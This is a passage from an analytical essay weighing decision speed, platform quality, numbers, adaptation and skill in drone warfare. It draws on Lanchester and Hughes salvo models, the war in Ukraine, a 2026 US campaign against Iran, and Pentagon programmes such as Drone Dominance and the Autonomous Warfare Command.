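CSBA ran three wargames to compare such a force with a traditional one and found evidence for many of the expected benefits. However, the software in the games was much simpler than a real control system would be, and the players tended to accept its plans with little question. The new force also had smaller and more varied units than the traditional one, so the results can't isolate the effect of speed.

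NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, describes the aim as an "optionality advantage", or having more possible courses of action than the opponent. This seems a better foundation for the theory than speed alone, because a force that quickly repeats one move soon becomes predictable.

### The rival explanations

Supporters of platform quality can point to physical limits that no decision can overcome. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a drone with a range of 15 km can't cross it however quickly its commander acts. CNAS (2024) recommended in a report on a possible war over Taiwan that the Pentagon buy more "good enough" longer-range drones, though it did not expect drones alone to win such a war. The qualifier "good enough" is important because a drone needs enough range to reach its target but may gain little from having more.

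Large drones also have to survive air defences. Lawfare quotes a Ukrainian pilot who thought Russia's had a 90% chance of shooting down the Gray Eagle, a large American drone. That is one pilot's opinion, but if it is roughly right, faster orders would not help the Gray Eagle much.

The argument for using many drones is based on their low cost. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, builds on political scientist Michael Horowitz's concept of "precise mass", large numbers of cheap weapons that can each hit a particular target. Davis calculates that the price of one Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, would buy more than 130 first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. If one drone in ten succeeds, the army gets 13 successes for the price of one missile.

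The one-in-ten rate is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend heavily on it. The drones would break even with a missile that never missed if only one in 130 succeeded. The calculation leaves out the pilots' time. If each flight takes 20 minutes, 130 flights take a single pilot 43 hours. Software that let one person direct several drones would make large numbers of them more useful, which is one reason people who argue for large numbers often also argue for better command software.

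Others put more weight on skill and organisation. In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that the way forces use cover, dispersal and cooperation between different arms explains victory better than their numbers or technology do. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) applied his argument to drones in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, where many commentators thought drones had revolutionised war. They concluded that the drones were vulnerable to air defences and electronic warfare, and depended on highly trained people and expensive supporting equipment.

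Their study covers drones that weigh more than 600 kg, so it can't show what thousands of small ones can do. They also found that skilful fighting depends much more on technology in the air than it does on land. For instance, a crew can't avoid a radar it has no means of detecting. This makes skill and platform quality hard to separate too.

Speed of adaptation differs from the speed of Boyd's loop as people usually describe it. A commander may take seconds to choose a target, whereas engineers may take weeks to change a drone's software, radio or tactics. Davis compares the contest to adapt to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which everyone has to run just to stay in the same place.

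Suppose that each new version of a drone gets through 40% of the time for six weeks, until the enemy finds a countermeasure, and 10% of the time after that:

| Time between new versions | Average share of drones that get through |
|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 40% |
| 12 weeks | 25% |
| 24 weeks | 17.5% |

The force that updates its drones every six weeks gets more than twice as many through as the one that takes 24 weeks, even if both choose their targets equally fast. A force can also be quick at choosing targets and slow at updating its drones, or the reverse. Excellent targeting software won't help much if the army needs a year to replace a radio that the enemy has learned to jam.

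### An illustration with Lanchester's square law

A simple model gives an idea of how much each advantage might be worth. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out during the First World War what happens when two forces fire aimed shots at each other. If side A has A units that each destroy enemy units at rate a, and side B has B units that each do so at rate b, then:

B's losses per second = a × A

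A's losses per second = b × B

A larger force benefits twice, because it fires more shots and loses fewer units as the enemy shrinks. The two equations imply that a × A² − b × B² stays constant during the fight. Each side's fighting strength is therefore its rate multiplied by the square of its numbers, and the stronger side wins if both fight to the end.

Decision speed and platform quality can both enter through the rate:

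rate = hit probability / (decision time + attack time)

If a decision takes 30 seconds and an attack takes 90, halving the decision time cuts the total from 120 to 105 seconds and raises the rate by 14%. If a decision takes 300 seconds and an attack takes 60, the same improvement cuts the total from 360 to 210 seconds and raises the rate by 71%. The table shows what happens if two equal forces of 100 units fight and one of them gains a single advantage:

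| Advantage | Fighting strength | Units left when the enemy has none |
|---|---|---|
| Half the decision time (30 s, with 90 s to attack) | 1.14 times | 35 of 100 |
| Half the decision time (300 s, with 60 s to attack) | 1.71 times | 65 of 100 |
| Twice the hit probability | 2 times | 71 of 100 |
| Twice the numbers | 4 times | 173 of 200 |

This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it suggests that the value of faster decisions depends on how slow they were to begin with. For the force that needs 300 seconds to decide, deciding ten times faster would cut the total from 360 to 90 seconds, which would be worth as much as doubling its numbers. The force that needs 30 seconds would gain less even from instant decisions, which would raise its rate by only a third.

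Faster decisions may also reduce accuracy. For the faster force, the benefit of halving decision time disappears if the hit probability drops from 50% to below 44%. The slower force can lose more accuracy before the benefit disappears, but it gains almost nothing if its hit probability drops to 30%.

Lanchester's equations assume that a surviving weapon, such as a tank, keeps firing at the same rate, so they don't suit one-way drones, which destroy themselves when they attack. They don't suit reconnaissance either. In the earlier search for a truck, doubling the number of randomly wandering drones raised the chance of finding it from 0.55 to 0.80, far less than a fourfold gain. The equations also assume that both sides always know where to shoot, so they don't suit deception, which makes the enemy fire at the wrong things or go to the wrong place.

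### Why one-way drones behave more like missiles

Davis thinks that drones fit another model better. Captain Wayne Hughes, an American naval researcher, studied ships that fire missiles in salvos. In its simplest form, his model subtracts the missiles that the defence can stop from those that the attacker fires. Suppose that 100 drones attack a base whose defenders can stop 80 of them:

| Change | Drones that get through |
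|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| The attacker sends 20% more drones | 40 |
| Harder-to-stop drones, so the defence stops only 60 | 40 |
| Faster decisions, so the defence has time to stop 90 | 10 |

Small changes have large effects here because the attack is already close to the most the defence can handle. If the attacker sent only 60 drones, the defenders would stop them all, and faster decisions would not help.

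Speed can matter more in Hughes's salvo model than in Lanchester's. If each side can destroy the other with one salvo, the side that finds its enemy and fires first may win before the other fires at all. Hughes's advice was to "fire effectively first". The salvo must be effective as well as early, because firing first with too few drones, or at the wrong place, wastes it and may reveal the attacker's position.

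Hughes had expected his work to favour a few powerful ships, but it showed that a weaker, well-dispersed fleet could destroy a stronger one. Davis similarly concludes that troops on land should stay spread out while within reach of enemy drones, and concentrate only briefly to take or defend an objective, after suppressing the drones nearby. Lanchester's law applies during this brief concentration. Whether a commander can bring scattered units together at the right moment depends on decision speed, but also on training and reliable communications.

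### What the fighting in Ukraine suggests

The war in Ukraine provides the most evidence, but nearly all of it concerns massed drones rather than true swarms. Russia's basic Geran drones mostly follow preprogrammed routes, and an FPV drone usually has its own pilot. The small groups that run Swarmer's software do coordinate, but nobody has published data comparing their hit and loss rates with those of similar drones flown separately. The war therefore provides evidence of what large numbers and better machines achieve, but very little evidence of how much a swarm gains from deciding faster.

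Russia's jet-powered drones provide the clearest recent evidence that platform quality matters. In the week of November 2026 described earlier, 23% of the jets got through, compared with 9% of the other drones, so Russia would have needed about 2.6 times as many of the other drones to get the same number past the defences. The comparison is rough because the two groups may have flown different routes, and the slower group probably included decoys.

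The jets' advantage came from the aircraft themselves, but it worked partly by leaving the defenders less time. Suppose radar detects a drone 20 km from its target. At 180 km/h it arrives after 400 seconds, and at 450 km/h after 160 seconds. Defenders who cut their decision time from 60 seconds to 10 would recover only 50 of the 240 seconds lost. They would also need interceptors fast enough to catch a jet.

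Jamming has mattered at least as much. In an earlier report on drones in Ukraine, CNAS (2024) judged that electronic warfare was the most effective way to stop them. Russia has since fitted Geran drones with antennas that resist jamming.

Jamming can matter more than a pilot's speed, as Davis's figures for FPV drones show. He estimates that one pilot could attack an approaching tank six times before it came close enough to fire back. If each attack has a 10% chance of success, there is a 47% chance that at least one of the six succeeds. If jamming halves the chance per attack to 5%, the overall chance falls to 26%. To make up the difference, the pilot would need to attack about twice as often in the same time. Faster decisions could hardly achieve that, because flying takes up most of the time.

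Fibre-optic drones avoid radio jamming by trailing a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video. The picture also stays clear close to the ground, where a radio signal often fades. Russian units used these drones heavily against Ukrainian supply roads during the fighting for the Kursk region in early 2025, and both armies now fly them.

The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag on trees. It also generally requires one pilot per drone, the arrangement that swarm software is meant to replace. Two armies with a strong interest in automation have still found it worthwhile. For many attacks, a reliable link seems to matter more than a faster or less labour-intensive way of giving orders.

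Cheap interceptor drones support the argument for adaptation. They made it affordable for Ukraine to shoot down slow Gerans and decoys, and in the summer of 2026 Russia began to send many more jet-powered drones. In November, Ukraine was still stopping a smaller share of these than of other drones. The change therefore gave Russia an advantage that lasted for months, which no decision within a single battle could have done.

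Evidence that drones destroy many tanks is harder to interpret. Davis cites reports that FPV drones account for half of Russia's T-90 tank losses. This shows that the drones are important, but not how many failed for each tank destroyed, or whether mines or artillery had already stopped the tank. The figure is consistent with his argument for large numbers of drones, but also with a small force of very accurate ones.

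Slower forces have avoided defeat in the war in Ukraine. Russian artillery inflicted heavy losses in 2022 despite responding slowly to sightings. The Delta map later helped at least some Ukrainian units respond much faster, but Russia was still launching hundreds of drones in a night in late 2026.

The larger force doesn't always win. In the German exercise, a small Ukrainian team succeeded against an American brigade. The Ukrainians shared information faster and were more experienced, so the result supports the case for skill and organisation about as well as the case for speed.

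### What the war with Iran can't separate

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 is an even less clear test. US forces had Maven, but they also had better aircraft, more precise weapons and better satellite intelligence. They would probably have done great damage even with slower software, and the number of targets they struck does not show how much the faster software added.

Maven could reportedly process far more targets a day than US forces struck, so extra aircraft or munitions would probably have added more strikes than faster processing. The first day may have been different, because planners had to coordinate more than 1,000 attacks before the Iranians could move or hide.

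The number of strikes is also a poor measure of the outcome, because a model that counts only hits would score even the strike on the school in Minab as a success.

The earlier study of Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh offers a more useful comparison because conditions varied within and between the wars. Calcara and colleagues found that differences in air defences, electronic warfare and the skill of the troops mattered more than drone enthusiasts had assumed. One of their recommendations is therefore that a larger power could rebalance a war in which drones are important by giving its ally air defences, jammers and trained people. This aid would not speed up decisions by the ally's own drones.

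A fairer test of decision speed would use the same drones, crews and targets, and change only the time allowed for decisions. Testers could then repeat it with twice the drones, better radios and less experienced crews. The test would have to include jamming and an opponent free to adapt, because a fast system often looks best when nothing unexpected happens. This would be expensive, but far cheaper than buying a whole force based on the wrong assumption.

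### What governments are buying

The Pentagon's largest recent orders for small drones are consistent with the argument for favoring quantity. Its Drone Dominance Program aims to acquire more than 200,000 by 2027, mostly cheap one-way attack drones. Companies compete in trials called Gauntlets, where military operators fly their drones. The first Gauntlet led to orders for about 30,000 drones. After the second, the department planned to buy about 60,000 from the best performers (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*).

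The trials also select for platform quality. In the second Gauntlet, operators made 1,858 flights with 23 types of drone from 19 companies. All 11 types tested at long distance reached 15 km, whereas only 24% of drones in the first Gauntlet had reached 10 km. The comparison is imperfect because one figure counts types and the other counts drones, but such a large change within the same year suggests that competition and repeated testing can improve drones quickly.

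Most of the 60,000 drones could still need a pilot each, so buying them doesn't create a swarm of that size. The range figures don't show how well the drones would work together or under jamming. The orchestrator challenge is a more direct investment in decision speed, since its software is meant to let one person coordinate many vehicles.

The Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, is mainly a bet on adaptation and organisation. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Ukraine's lesson was "the need for a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt", not that one type of drone wins wars. The command is supposed to bring soldiers, engineers and companies together so that combat experience quickly leads to new equipment. The services will also create career paths for specialists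 in autonomous warfare.

A preparatory team called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to get the Autonomous Warfare Command working. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the team plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. The mission statement mentions both adaptation and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to stop the drones than they cost to build. The new command needs legislation from Congress, so it could arrive late or with less authority than Hegseth wants.

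Hegseth chose the name because an outnumbered English army beat the French at Agincourt in 1415 with the longbow, a cheap weapon that defeated expensive armour. The larger army lost, so the example doesn't support the argument that numbers decide battles. The victory also depended partly on skill, because archers needed years of practice to use the longbow well. Vincent points out that France later won the war.

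Task Force Easy is a smaller unit with a similar purpose. Its commander, Colonel Michael Penn, says in Vincent (2026), *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy*, "We're slower, less effective." He was talking about how quickly the US military adopts new technology, not how quickly it chooses targets. The task force works on FPV attack drones and small ground vehicles, and it is setting up a team to develop tactics and help with training. Penn calls the goal "adaptation dominance". The task force also takes part in Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project on drones that work together, so it may eventually contribute to true swarms.

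The US Air Force is spending much more per aircraft on its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. The first two designs, from General Atomics and Anduril, flew in 2025. In 2023, the Air Force used a planning figure of 1,000 aircraft and hoped to pay no more than about a third of an F-35's price for each. These aircraft fit the case for platform quality because they need the speed, range and payload to keep up with a fighter. But the Air Force is also trying to afford more aircraft than it could if all of them were crewed.

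| Programme | What it mainly provides | Position it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance Program | Cheap attack drones in very large quantities | Numbers |
| Orchestrator challenge | Software to direct many vehicles | Decision speed |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Closer links between users and makers, and specialist careers | Adaptation, and skill and organisation |
| Task Force Easy | Quicker redesign, new tactics and training | Adaptation, and skill and organisation |
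| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Range, speed and payload at a lower price than a crewed fighter | Platform quality |

China is also developing both costly and cheap uncrewed aircraft, although it publishes little about how many it buys. At its September 2025 military parade, it displayed several large jet-powered combat drones, which fit the case for platform quality. Its civilian drone industry, the largest in the world, would give it a strong start if it decided to rely on large numbers of drones instead. Davis asks what will happen if China begins to mass-produce military drones, given that Ukraine, with a far smaller economy, can afford to make four million a year.

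The Jiu Tian, a large uncrewed Chinese jet that first flew in December 2025, is designed to combine the two approaches by releasing smaller drones in flight. It can carry many small drones farther than they could fly on their own. But if an enemy shoots down the jet before it releases them, the whole group is lost.
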